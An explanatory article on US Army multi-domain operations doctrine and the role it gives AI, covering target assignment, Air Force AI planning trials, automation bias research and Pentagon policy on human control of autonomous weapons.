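# US multi-domain operations doctrine and the role it gives to artificial intelligence

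## What multi-domain operations means and where the doctrine came from

Multi-domain operations is the US Army's account of how it would fight an opponent able to contest five domains at once: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. It is mainly meant for fighting China or Russia. The Army developed the idea in 2017 and 2018 as a proposal for a future force, and in October 2022 adopted it as guidance for its existing force. The Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), then the Army headquarters responsible for both concepts and manuals, set out the idea at length in a 2018 pamphlet, *The U.S. Army in Multi-Domain Operations, 2028*. In the foreword, General Mark Milley, then the Army's Chief of Staff, already put artificial intelligence first in a list of technologies that were changing the character of war.

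### The problem of stand-off

TRADOC built the concept around a problem it called stand-off, meaning a separation in distance, time and politics that lets an opponent achieve its aims before the United States and its allies can respond. Short of war, the separation is mostly political. Disinformation, cyberattacks, local proxies and troops exercising near a border leave a target state and its allies unsure what is happening, so the alliance reacts late.

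In war the separation becomes physical. Taking Russia as its model, TRADOC described a defence in layers. Long-range missiles threaten the headquarters, equipment stores and transport links that US forces would need to arrive, while long-range air defences keep their aircraft at a distance. Jamming, cyberattack and anti-satellite weapons cut communications and blind reconnaissance. Under that cover, massed rocket launchers and cannon destroy the defenders already in place, and ground forces take the territory and dig in. Military planners call such layers "anti-access and area denial" systems. Their purpose is a fait accompli, a limited conquest completed within days that the United States could reverse only with losses it would not accept.

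TRADOC thought US forces had made the problem worse by growing used to fighting in sequence, with a long air and naval bombardment followed by a ground attack on an enemy already close to collapse. This approach requires control of the air and sea from the start, and it takes too long against an opponent who can finish in days. TRADOC also saw weaknesses that US forces could target. Russian command is highly centralised and adapts slowly, Russia has few long-range launchers and munitions for them, and it cannot sustain heavy losses among the air defences that protect them.

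The diagnosis depends on a large simplification. TRADOC acknowledged that the Russian and Chinese armies differ but assumed they operate similarly enough for an analysis of Russia to serve for both, with adjustments later as China's forces developed. Priorities had shifted by 2022, when Milley's successor, General James McConville, called Russia the "acute threat" and China the "pacing challenge", meaning the opponent against which the Army measures itself. A land war in eastern Europe and a war over Taiwan would make very different demands on an army, and the 2022 manual includes a chapter on operations in maritime environments.

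### From AirLand Battle to the 2018 concept

AirLand Battle was a doctrine for using ground and air forces together to attack Soviet reinforcements far behind the front. *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* (Maxwell, 2025) traces the doctrine in its full form to the 1982 edition of the Army's operations manual. General Donn Starry led its development after studying the Arab–Israeli War of 1973, and the Army credits it with the rapid defeat of Iraqi forces in Kuwait in 1991.

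TRADOC believed that China and Russia had spent the following twenty-five years learning how to counter that method. The first full response was *Multi-Domain Battle*, an October 2017 draft marked "not for implementation". It covered the years 2025 to 2040 and applied to the Marine Corps and special operations forces as well as the Army. It proposed positioning forces more carefully before a war, building formations that can keep fighting when cut off, and bringing capabilities from several domains together at a chosen time and place.

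TRADOC Pamphlet 525-3-1, which carries the date 27 November 2018 (the Congressional Research Service gives December), replaced the draft and narrowed it to the Army alone. TRADOC gave two reasons for changing "Battle" to "Operations" in the title. The new word took in rivalry short of war as well as war itself, and it better suited the joint nature of modern warfare, "joint" being the military's word for anything that involves more than one service. The three components survived as "tenets":

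- Calibrated force posture is the right mix of units already abroad, units ready to deploy from the United States, and national assets such as satellites and cyber forces. It includes the legal authority to use them early.
- Multi-domain formations are units that can operate across several domains against a near-equal enemy. Brigades, divisions and corps would need to keep attacking for several days with their supply lines under threat.
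- Convergence is the rapid and continuous combination of capabilities from all domains, so that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the parts.

The pamphlet then lays out five steps. Army forces first *compete* by training partners, gathering intelligence, countering disinformation and showing that they are ready to fight, in the hope of deterring an attack. If deterrence fails, they *penetrate* the enemy's defences, striking its long-range weapons so that reinforcements can cross the ocean and enter the theatre. Next they *dis-integrate* those defences. The word is hyphenated because the aim is to break up a system by destroying the parts that hold it together, such as command posts and sensors, without having to destroy every launcher. They then *exploit* the openings by manoeuvring to isolate and defeat enemy units on the ground. Finally they *re-compete* by securing what they have won,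 rebuilding partner forces and returning to rivalry short of war.

Under TRADOC's ambitious timetable for the middle of this sequence, forces in the right positions would break into the enemy's defences within days and defeat the enemy within weeks rather than months. The political aim is more modest. It is to return to competition on favourable terms rather than to force the enemy's surrender, which is a sensible limit against opponents with nuclear weapons.

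### From concept to doctrine

A concept proposes how a future force might fight, while doctrine guides how the present force should fight. The 2018 pamphlet was a concept, in which TRADOC described the Army of 2028 and acknowledged that some of the equipment might not have reached every unit by then. Richard Creed, who heads the directorate at Fort Leavenworth that writes the Army's manuals, told Breaking Defense (2022) that doctrine has to work for the force that exists, because "You go to war with the Army you have." The Army still calls multi-domain operations its "operational concept" in its doctrine manuals, but there the term means the doctrine's organising idea rather than a proposal awaiting a decision.

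Well before a concept becomes doctrine, it guides what the Army buys and how it organizes its units. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a short briefing for members of Congress, describes the main changes. Divisions and corps take back the leading combat role they had largely lost to brigades, and the Army is creating five Multi-Domain Task Forces to coordinate attacks on anti-access networks across a whole theatre.

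The idea became doctrine with the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations*, a field manual dated 1 October 2022 and written mainly for the commanders and staffs of brigades and larger formations. *FM 3-0* defines multidomain operations, which it spells without a hyphen, as "the combined arms employment of all joint and Army capabilities" to gain and use advantages over an enemy. Combined arms is the old practice of using different kinds of force together, such as tanks, infantry and artillery, so that each makes up for what the others lack. Multidomain operations are meant to achieve objectives, defeat enemy forces and consolidate gains for the joint commander, who directs the services together. An advantage may be physical, informational or human. In one of the manual's examples, a commander destroys an elite enemy formation first because its loss will shake the confidence of the other units.

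The manual has four tenets where the pamphlet had three, and only convergence appears in both lists. Agility is the ability to move and adjust faster than the enemy. Endurance is the ability to keep going over time, despite heavy casualties and failing communications. Depth means extending operations in time, space or purpose, to attack the enemy throughout its formations and leave it nowhere safe to recover. The lists differ because the two documents have different purposes. The pamphlet's other two tenets, force posture and the design of formations, are matters for the people who plan and pay for an army, and a division commander in the middle of a war can do little about either. A commander can build the 2022 tenets into a plan and check the plan against them. The manual also lists nine "imperatives", including the pursuit of "decision dominance", an edge over the enemy in making decisions.

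Both texts depend on mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates the purpose of an operation and leaves them to decide how to achieve it. It is an approach to command and control, the Army's term for the authority, people, processes and equipment by which commanders direct forces. The U.S. Army considers mission command essential because it expects radios and data links to fail in the kind of war it describes, and a unit that waits for instructions will miss its chance. Yet combining effects from five domains takes detailed central planning. The manual therefore calls for central planning and local execution, and warns that too much synchronisation limits subordinates' initiative and undermines mission command. This is sensible, but it leaves the balance to each commander's judgement.

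The Pentagon's counterpart across the services is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), an effort to connect their sensors, commanders and weapons. When it includes allies, it is called CJADC2.

### The 2025 revision and the new commands

The Army issued a revised FM 3-0 in March 2025. The definition of multidomain operations barely changed. In the text that Maxwell reproduces, advantages "that achieve" objectives became advantages "to achieve" them, and the manual now credits the definition to a companion publication, ADP 3-0. The more substantial changes came from the war in Ukraine. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026) lists new case studies from that war and two imperatives that Robert Ault, Creed's deputy, presented as new. The imperatives are to protect against constant observation and to make contact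 using sensors, unmanned systems or the smallest element possible.

Calling these instructions new overstates the change, because the 2022 list already told commanders to account for constant observation and to make first contact with the smallest element possible. The revision used a firmer verb in the first instruction and told commanders in the second to make first contact using a machine rather than a soldier. It may also have added sections on operations in nuclear environments and on special operations forces in a crisis. An annotated contents list on an anonymous Korean blog, *Army Operations*, marks both as additions. The blog is weak evidence, but neither heading appears in the 2022 contents, and Maxwell, a retired Special Forces colonel, found that the revision covered special operations more thoroughly than any earlier edition.

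The Army still treated the March 2025 edition as its capstone operations manual on 30 March 2026, the latest date for which its status is clear. By then, officials were describing a process that continually updates the manuals and quickly incorporates soldiers' experience with drones, so the next changes may well come piecemeal.

The Army inactivated TRADOC on 26 September 2025 in a ceremony at Fort Eustis, Virginia (Borgeson, 2025, *Turning the page*). Its successor, the Transformation and Training Command, merged the Army's training and modernisation commands and held its activation ceremony in Austin, Texas, on 2 October (Borgeson, 2025, *Transformation and Training Command activated*). A subordinate Futures and Concepts Command, active since 12 February 2026, now develops the Army's operational concepts and experiments with them (Military Times, 2026, *Army marks elevation of futures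 and concepts to full command*). Any successor to the 2018 pamphlet would presumably start there.

### Whether any of it is new

Sceptics say multi-domain operations is combined arms under a new name. Breaking Defense headed its explanation of the 2022 manual "New Tools, Ancient Techniques". The Congressional Research Service (CRS) makes the same point about "indirect competition", a part of the doctrine that the Army described in a 2021 paper. The term covers overseas exercises, exchanges between armed forces, basing and disaster relief, and CRS calls it a "re-designation" of traditional activities. CRS also quotes a 2024 commentary that describes multi-domain operations as faddish and raises the possibility that it will fall out of favour, as the earlier idea of effects-based operations did.

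The Army's *Multi-Domain Battle* describes its ideas as "in many ways" evolutionary. It acknowledges that competition, force posture and resilient formations were not new ideas. It claims novelty only for convergence, and presents even that as an evolution of combined arms.

The 2022 manual contains a blunter answer: "All operations are multidomain operations." Even a small unit relies on satellite positioning and communications, and on ships and aircraft it does not control, so its leaders need to know what they would do without them. This is good advice for a company commander, but it is a weak reply to the sceptics, because a term that fits every operation does not distinguish one way of fighting from another.

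The Army has a better reply, based on the enemy and the degree of integration. US forces have used space and cyberspace for more than two decades, McConville wrote in the manual's foreword, but never against an opponent able to contest them effectively there. In 2018 TRADOC said the difference from older practice was that the Army would apply the capabilities of all the services earlier, faster, in greater quantity and at lower levels of command. This can be a demanding change even if the principle is old. Air, space and cyberspace units each take requests on their own schedule and by their own rules, and the 2022 manual advises ground commanders who ask for their help at short notice not to let the mission depend on getting it.

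## Convergence and the work expected of AI

Convergence is the one tenet that the 2018 concept and the 2022 doctrine share, but the Army changed its meaning. In 2018 TRADOC defined it as a process, the "rapid and continuous integration" of capabilities in all domains, in the electromagnetic spectrum (radio, radar and other signals) and in the information environment. In 2022 the U.S. Army called it "an outcome created by the concerted employment of capabilities from multiple domains and echelons" (levels of command such as a division or a corps). Forces produce this outcome by acting against several decisive points in combination.

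The change affects how much computing convergence requires. TRADOC complained that the services combined their efforts only occasionally, with each preparing its own part and coordinating it with the others for a particular operation. Continuous integration would require them to recombine those efforts as targets appear and disappear, which takes a constant flow of data and fast calculation. Convergence defined as an outcome can be achieved with a good plan made the day before. The 2022 manual lets commanders produce effects simultaneously or in sequence, check whether they worked and attack again if they did not.

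### Stimulate, see, strike

TRADOC claimed two advantages for convergence over fighting in a single domain. One is cross-domain synergy, which extends the principle of combined arms across domains. For example, jamming a radar for a few minutes does no lasting damage but may let an aircraft come close enough to destroy the radar. TRADOC considered synergy necessary because US forces would not have the numbers to prevail against a near-equal enemy without it.

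The other advantage is layered options, meaning several different combinations ready for use against the same enemy. The commander then does not depend on one sensor or one weapon, and the enemy has to guard against every combination. TRADOC added that the combinations must be relatively simple for friendly forces to carry out, because otherwise the complexity burdens both sides.

The combinations take the form "stimulate-see-strike", or just "see-strike". Long-range launchers and air-defence radars survive by hiding and staying silent, so US forces first provoke them into revealing themselves. In TRADOC's example, enemy rocket launchers fire at a decoy command post. A radar that traces rockets back to their origin, or a high-altitude balloon with infrared sensors, then locates the launchers, and a strike must follow within minutes. For strikes, Army long-range missiles are the cheapest and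 most responsive choice, but their long flight time suits them to stationary targets. Stealth fighters are better against targets that are moving or whose position is only roughly known.

Each large Russian ground formation has several dozen long-range systems of this kind and hundreds of shorter-range rocket launchers and guns. Against the more numerous shorter-range weapons, TRADOC dropped elaborate provocations and proposed linking particular sensors directly to particular weapons, such as a radar to an artillery unit. Because these links are already in place, units have little to work out when they fire.

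### What the texts ask of AI

The running text of the 2018 pamphlet names artificial intelligence in six places.

| Subject of the passage | What TRADOC wrote about AI |
|---|---|
| Foreword | AI is among the technologies changing the character of war |
| China as a competitor | China has a "world-leading" process for developing AI |
| Soldiers and leaders | AI-enabled interfaces between people and machines make human decisions faster and more accurate |
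| Intelligence on enemy defences | High-volume analysis and AI-enabled links from sensors to weapons are "the key" to converging capabilities |
| Finding long-range weapons | Analysts use AI "or other computer assistive technologies" to work through surveillance data |
| Fighting in dense cities | The effort of collecting and processing intelligence makes AI-enabled processes necessary |

The remarks on China and on the character of war do not assign AI a task. Most of the others concern sifting data, either to recognise targets or for "cross-cueing", in which a detection by one sensor automatically points another at the same spot. The pamphlet's strongest claim about AI is that AI-enabled links are part of "the key", but a page or so later TRADOC accepted either AI or some other computer aid. Appendix B, which lists the capabilities the Army would need, includes "new tools to more rapidly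 converge capabilities" but does not mention AI.

In the 2022 manual, commanders achieve convergence through overlapping surveillance, targeting meetings, detailed planning and clear orders. The manual does not mention AI where it defines convergence or explains how to achieve it, as one would expect of a manual for the existing force.

The joint programme is much more explicit about the role of AI. In its *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), the Department of Defense divides command and control into three functions, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and expects automation and AI to speed up the whole process.

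To *sense* is to gather data from every domain and share it. This depends on what the department calls a data fabric, a common environment with standard interfaces that let the services' separate systems exchange information. To *make sense* is to use the data to understand the battlefield and predict what the enemy will do. At this stage, AI and machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) are meant to "help accelerate the commander's decision cycle", while automatic exchanges between machines extract and process data directly from the sensors. To *act* is to make a decision and pass it on. Planning and decision-support software helps the commander do this.

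The summary sets no standard for how accurate any of these tools must be. It also puts very different tasks under one heading. An AI system can learn to recognise a rocket launcher in an image from many past examples, but it has few to learn from when predicting an enemy general's intentions.

### From many pairings to AI

The case for AI is implicit in both the Army's concept and the joint strategy. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

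- Convergence requires commanders to match many sensors, weapons and targets, and to match them again whenever the situation changes.
- Many targets are exposed for only a few minutes.
- Human staffs cannot find good matches among so many possibilities in that time.
- Commanders therefore need AI.

Planners have to compare whole assignments of weapons to targets, because the best overall plan may not include the best single pairing. Suppose a launcher and an aircraft face a radar and a command post, and planners score each pairing by multiplying the likely damage by the target's importance. The launcher scores 9 against the radar and 8 against the command post. The aircraft scores 7 against the radar and 2 against the command post. A planner who starts with the best single pairing assigns the launcher to the radar, which leaves the aircraft with the command post and gives a total of 11. Swapping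 the targets gives 8 + 7 = 15.

The number of ways to assign weapons to targets grows very fast as more of each are added. With 10 weapons and 10 targets, one weapon to each target, there are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible assignments, more than any staff could compare by hand.

A computer can also find the best assignment without comparing them all, by using the Hungarian algorithm, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955. The algorithm turns the scores into a table in which lower numbers are better. It subtracts the smallest entry in each row from every entry in that row, then does the same for each column. This does not change which assignment is best, because every assignment uses each row and each column exactly once. If ten zeros now lie in ten different rows and ten different columns, they mark the best assignment. Otherwise, the algorithm adjusts the table and checks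 again. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of weapons, so a laptop solves the ten-by-ten case in a fraction of a second.

The example supports the claim that staffs need computers, but not that they need machine learning, because the algorithm is some seventy years old and learns nothing. Real problems are harder. Adding a choice among ten sensors raises the number of possible combinations to about 13 trillion, and no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly as three-way problems of this kind grow. But planners can usually accept a nearly best answer, and ordinary optimisation software is good at finding one. The case for machine learning is stronger earlier in the chain, where a camouflaged launcher has to be picked out from thousands of civilian and military signals and nobody can write adequate rules for doing so. This is also the work that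 TRADOC mostly had in mind.

The calculation in the example takes so little time that the commander has almost all of the available minutes to decide, so the example also does not show that a machine should make the decision.

The scores are the weak point because they depend on accurate target locations and on agreement about what each target is worth. They also don't account for later needs. TRADOC described the best munitions as practically a fixed stock, since factories cannot replace them as fast as a war would consume them. An assignment that is ideal now may therefore waste missiles that the campaign will need next week.

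### Trials and early use

Officials said that the Army's first Project Convergence exercise, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2020, cut the time from detecting a target to firing on it from about 20 minutes to about 20 seconds. Software called FIRESTORM recommended which weapon to use. This is the developer's figure from a demonstration, and it measures only speed, not whether the recommendations were good. The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) describes soldiers fighting alongside robots at the series' fifth "Capstone" event, at Fort Irwin in California.

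The 18th Airborne Corps has gone further towards regular use by adopting the Maven Smart System, which brings data from many sources onto one screen and uses image recognition to flag possible targets. According to the corps, about 20 people using Maven in exercises could match the output of a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if this comparison overstates the benefit, the software probably saves a lot of labour. But an exercise does not reproduce an enemy working hard to deceive the image recognition.

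The most informative numbers come from the Air Force, which ran three trials in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second, held in Las Vegas in July, tested almost exactly the problem in the example above, choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Software teams watched crews work unaided and had two weeks to build tools for them. According to the U.S. Air Force, the organisers then compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

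The Air Force reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the machines responded in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human teams, with accuracy "on par" with theirs. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's part of JADC2, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reported hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs.

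Subtle errors are a serious problem at this volume. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person checking them as they arrived would have had just over half a second for each. Once machines can produce options this easily, the scarce resource is the expertise to tell which ones would work, and generating more options does not add to it.

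Results from the third trial were much better. The U.S. Air Force reported that AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, accounting for fuel, risk, timing and routes, and that 97 percent of those from the best tools were viable. Human planners took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options were viable. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told readers of Breaking Defense (2026), through an official article, that the team saw no hallucinations. The comparison somewhat favours the AI tools because it sets the best of them against typical human performance. Even so, the wide gap is hard to dismiss, and it undercuts any assumption that human plans are a safe standard. The tools have not yet been tested to see whether they keep their lead when the enemy has corrupted or cut off their data.

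The Army's current programme, Next Generation Command and Control, aims to replace many separate command systems with shared data and applications. The 4th Infantry Division began trying out a prototype in 2025. That September, an internal Army memorandum rated the prototype a very high security risk because the Army could not control which users saw which data, monitor what they did or confirm that the software was secure. Army officials replied that the developers had since dealt with the problems. Early prototypes often have such faults, but these bear directly on the concept because connecting so many systems gives an intruder access to more of them.

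### The record of the joint programme

The algorithms need data from all the services, and the Pentagon's record on sharing it is poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Battle Management* (2023) that JADC2 was still at an early stage and that its strategy consisted of broad goals. The GAO then spent more than two years on a fuller review, interviewing officials from the military services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations.

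GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes an effort that began in 2019 and still had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress. The services pursued their projects "largely in isolation". Analysts in operations centres still read data from one system and typed it into another, which GAO calls "swivel chair" analysis. Excessive classification kept commands from sharing data, and the programme's leaders told GAO that they had no remit to solve such problems. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for the work in fiscal year 2025.

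These findings weaken the case for AI by showing that the obstacle is often incompatible formats and rules about who may see what, which better algorithms would not change. They do not show that the tools fail. In its modernisation strategy, as GAO reports it, the Pentagon concedes that its organisations cannot use AI effectively on the large volumes of data reaching these centres. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations in full and the third in part. The programme continues, and in April 2026 The Watch still presented it as a cornerstone of US and allied security.

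### When the network breaks

A deeper objection is that convergence depends on the communications that TRADOC expected an enemy to attack. If such an attack succeeded, a force that had learned to fight through a shared network could be worse off than one that never had it.

The Army and the Pentagon have two replies. The technical reply is to build networks that lose capacity gradually instead of collapsing. TRADOC called for several separate channels hardened against interference. It also wanted corps headquarters to analyse the bulky data from satellites and balloons and send brigades only short messages, which are more likely to get through jamming. Layered options also help, because if one sensor or link is lost, others still work.

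The other response is mission command, which does not need constant contact with headquarters. The Department of Defense wants commanders and staffs to train with sensors and communications badly degraded or disabled. TRADOC expected an independent brigade to be able to keep attacking for 72 to 96 hours.

Mission command should keep a cut-off brigade fighting, but it is a weaker defence of convergence, because the brigade would still have lost most of the satellites, aircraft and distant missiles that convergence was supposed to bring it. Isolation would disrupt the use of AI in particular. TRADOC placed the high-volume analysis with corps and field armies, the headquarters with enough computing power and staff, so units in contact with the enemy would depend on long, vulnerable links for the results. Putting smaller tools in the brigades would shorten the links, but the tools could work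 only with what the brigade's own sensors detect.

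## Decision speed and human control

The 2022 manual tells commanders to pursue decision dominance, which the U.S. Army defines as a desired state in which a force makes decisions, counters the enemy's information warfare, strengthens morale on its own side and affects the enemy's decisions more effectively than the enemy does. Speed is part of this, but the Army says it matters only relative to the enemy, and that any lead is temporary because the enemy adapts. A small lead can be enough if a commander exploits it repeatedly. Commanders who could act sooner should still wait when the situation calls for it, because the aim is "meaningful—not merely rapid—action".

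Because decision speed is measured relative to the enemy's, slowing the enemy helps as much as speeding up. If a US headquarters needs 30 minutes to react to a change and its opponent needs 40, cutting the US time to 10 minutes widens the lead from 10 minutes to 30. Jamming or deception that delays the opponent by another 20 minutes has the same effect without reducing the time US officers have to think.

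Officials have often made the case for speed without these qualifications. McConville's foreword to the same manual puts speed first among the principles behind "future decision dominance". The JADC2 strategy promises an information advantage "at the speed of relevance". General John Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, went further in a 2021 talk at West Point reported by Wired, asking whether a person facing a swarm of drones could make a hundred separate decisions to engage, and whether a human needed to be involved at all.

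### From speed to delegation

The argument behind Murray's question has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The side that decides faster wins.
2. People are the slowest step in deciding.
3. Therefore people should do less of the deciding.

Some fights do require fast decisions. By the U.S. Army's estimate, a command post has only a few minutes to move once the enemy has detected it, and a crew under missile attack may have less. But sometimes the enemy wants a quick response. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan flew old Soviet An-2 aircraft by remote control towards Armenian air defences. The defenders fired, which revealed their positions, and Azerbaijan destroyed them with drones and artillery. Deciding faster would only have exposed the Armenian crews sooner.

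The second premise holds for planning, as the Air Force's 2025 trials showed. Approving a strike is a different task, though, and much of the delay may come from other steps. A hypothetical strike might take 22 minutes: 5 to confirm the target, 8 to move the data between incompatible systems, 3 for an officer's approval and 6 for the missile's flight. Abolishing the approval would save 3 minutes, while cutting the data transfer to 2 minutes would save 6. GAO's findings on data sharing suggest that this bottleneck is realistic.

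Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the person who decides could use the time that software saves on calculation. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay go further, arguing that AI makes people more important in war. They treat prediction, data and judgement as complements, which are goods that people use together. Machine learning makes prediction easier, where prediction means using data to fill in missing information. This makes good data and judgement about which outcomes matter more valuable, because prediction needs both.

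Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the quality of the data and the clarity of the aims. Machines can take over tasks with good data and clear aims, while people should decide when the data are poor and the aims are disputed. Tasks with good data but difficult aims suit people and machines working together. The dangerous combination is clear aims with poor data, which they call "premature automation". Many targets in multi-domain operations could fall into this group. Everyone agrees that an enemy missile launcher should be destroyed, but the enemy tries to corrupt the data about where the launcher is.

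Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen go further in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2024). They argue that command requires inferring the best explanation from a few ambiguous clues, that machine learning only generalises from examples, and that more data or computing power won't overcome this limitation. Their position is hard to defend, at least for planning, after the best AI tools outperformed human planners in the Air Force's third trial. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument holds up better because it doesn't depend on machines staying bad at planning. Even with a good plan, a commander still has to decide how many civilian deaths to accept for a bridge and be accountable for that decision.

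### Approving, supervising and setting limits

"Human control" covers at least three arrangements, which differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. The July 2026 Just Security analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the usual academic terms to the Pentagon's categories.

| What the person does | Usual name | Closest Pentagon category | If the person does nothing |
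|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No attack takes place |
| Watches and can intervene | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The attack goes ahead |
| Only sets limits beforehand, such as an area, a time and a type of target | Out of the loop | Autonomous | The attack goes ahead, perhaps with no way to stop it |

Whether a weapon has a person "in the loop" or "on the loop" can depend on orders as much as on engineering. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and the drones can carry out a whole mission on their own. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator made the final decision to attack. A force that keeps a person in the loop by choice can stop doing so in the middle of a war, when the pressure for speed is greatest.

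The boundaries are also less firm than they appear in the table. The Pentagon counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank that the swarm can find, and who would be responsible for a mistake.

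### When checking takes longer than finding

Suppose software nominates 60 targets an hour and a careful check of each takes three minutes. One officer can check 20 an hour, so the unit must add two officers, cut each check to one minute, or accept a backlog that grows by 40 targets an hour.

The backlog soon becomes useless. After one hour, the newest nomination has two hours of checking ahead of it, and a mobile launcher will have left long before the officer reaches it. The officer will sensibly start with the most promising targets rather than work through the nominations in order. If the software ranks the targets, its ranking determines which 20 a person will look at.

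Shortening the checks is the easiest remedy. Suppose officers receive 60 nominations an hour and one in 20 is wrong, or three an hour. If a careful check catches two of those three and a hurried check catches one, hurrying doubles the wrong approvals from one an hour to two. The records would look the same in either case, showing an officer's approval for every target.

Adding officers preserves the quality of the checks but reduces the staff savings that made the software attractive. The 18th Airborne Corps praised Maven for needing far fewer people than an older targeting staff. Whether the smaller staff is purely a gain depends on how many of the older staff were finding targets and how many were checking them.

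The best-known account of shrinking checks comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that personnel sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target nominated by the Lavender system, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the sources were anonymous, but the arithmetic shows how such a practice could arise without anyone ordering it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned US lawmakers that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

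### How readily people defer

Extra time helps only if people use it to question the machine's advice. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such advice too easily "automation bias".

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the broadest test of automation bias in a military scenario, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If this pattern carries over to soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could do more harm than good. But the participants were members of the public and had nothing at stake.

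*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments with a total of more than 500 participants. Participants saw brief images of enemies and civilians, decided whether to order a strike and then heard a robot's random recommendation. When the recommendation contradicted their decision, most changed it. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

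Professional training offers only partial protection against bad advice from AI. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed written cases with the help of a language model. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received only sound advice. The trial tested medical rather than military decisions, but the physicians were experts working in their own field and had more time than a targeting officer would.

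All three studies measure what happens when the advice is bad, but deferring to good advice is sensible. An officer who had accepted every plan from the best tool in the Air Force's third trial would have done better than the human planners. People can also err by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread a display that correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, and shot it down, killing 290 people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on service with a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement over autonomous weapons, but acknowledges in the title that soldiers make these mistakes too.

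A fair evaluation compares the errors people and machines make together with the errors either makes alone. People may also find it harder to contribute as the software improves, because an officer who finds a single error in a week of checking probably won't stay alert the way one who finds an error in every three nominations does. Armed forces can test for this by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the officers catch.

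### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

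The phrase does not require a person to approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank before the 2023 revision, pointed out that Pentagon policy never used the words "human in the loop". The phrase also has no agreed definition. In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, US diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. This is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack and a drone over a city need different rules, but it also makes the standard very hard to fail.

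The firmer requirements concern testing and approval. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces receive them. Exemptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons.

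Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review as well, and the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets therefore falls largely outside it. If the software nominates 60 targets an hour and an officer approves each one, a missile fired at one of those targets is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, even if the officer took 20 seconds to do so. The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind the officer, but the Pentagon's most detailed safeguards apply to the weapon, even though much of the judgement may already have shifted from the officer to the software.

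That text may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines as AI that can be monitored and corrected as needed. This definition fits a supervisor on the loop better than an officer who approves each strike.

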